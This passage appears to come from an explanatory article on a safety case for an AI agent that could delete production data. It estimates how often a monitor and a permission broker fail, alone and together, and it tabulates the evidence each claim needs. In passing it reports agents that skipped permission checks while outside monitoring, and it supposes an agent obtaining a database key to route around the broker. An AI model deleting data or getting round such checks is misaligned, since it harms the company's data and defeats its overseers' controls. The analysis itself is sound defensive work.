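Hiding the key becomes valuable once the broker checks operations. If the agent could read the key, it could send commands straight to the database. If it did so in 2% of its attempts, the monitor would still stop 83% of these, but expected deletions would rise to 0.85 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.018 a month, about 21 times as many. The 1,000 failed extraction attempts therefore belong in the corrected case, as evidence that the agent cannot use the key to get around the broker.

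### When two layers fail together

The figure of 0.00085 deletions a month assumes that the two layers fail independently. The chance that both fail on the same attempt is at most 0.001, the failure rate of the better layer. If the broker failed only on attempts that the monitor also missed, the company could expect 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 deletions a month, about six times as many.

This ceiling holds only if the broker's rate of one in 1,000 covers all real use. A test of the broker would usually leave out tasks in which someone had switched it off. In the August case, the agents that skipped permission checks were also outside the monitoring. Suppose a similar setting disabled both of the company's layers for 1% of tasks. Those tasks would produce 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 unblocked deletions a month. The total would be about 0.051, roughly 60 times the independent figure. The company would expect a deletion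 about every 20 months instead of about once a century.

The layers can also share an input. Most of the actions that Anthropic's classifier missed, for example, were ones it wrongly classified as approved by the user. If the company's broker relied on the same interpretation of the user's request, it might allow many of the deletions that the monitor missed. If it allowed half of them, it would only halve the risk, leaving an expected 0.425 deletions a month.

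The monitor's rate is also uncertain. The confidence interval around Anthropic's figure corresponds to roughly 0.45 to 1.5 deletions a month with the monitor alone. The same calculation gives about four a month with the 81% miss rate from the outside test.

### The corrected claims

A corrected case replaces the single claim about the key with several claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Kind | Evidence it needs |
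|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts to delete production data at most once per 10,000 tasks | Behavioral | A count of attempts in a large sample of real tasks, including those the safeguards blocked |
| The monitor stops at least 83% of these attempts | Behavioral | Tests on deletion attempts by the same model, with the same evidence available to the monitor |
| The agent cannot obtain the database key | Confidentiality | Extraction attempts, and a search for copies in files, logs and messages |
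| Every deletion has to pass through the broker | Behavioral | Attempts to delete data without the broker, including through backups and the hosting company's controls |
| The broker wrongly passes at most one deletion in 1,000 | Behavioral | About 3,000 varied deletion requests, all refused |
| No common cause disables both layers more often than the case assumes | Behavioral | A list of shared settings, inputs and administrators, and a count of tasks that ran without either layer |
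| The company can restore deleted data | Neither, because it concerns recovery | Regular restoration from a backup that the agent cannot change |

The top claim also has to change, because none of these tests can show that "the agent will not delete production data." The company could instead claim that it expects no more than 0.06 deletions a month, given its current workload, model and settings. That figure allows for the 1% of tasks without safeguards and leaves a small margin. A new model could change the first two rates, and a new database tool could open a route around the broker, so either would require new tests.

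The company can check for shared failures directly by sending the broker the deletion attempts that the monitor missed. If the broker refuses 3,000 of these in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such attempts is about one in 1,000. The monitor would miss only 0.85 real attempts a month, so collecting 3,000 would take almost 300 years. The company therefore has to stage most of them, and include the cases most likely to get past both layers, such as a user's vague request to clean up old data.
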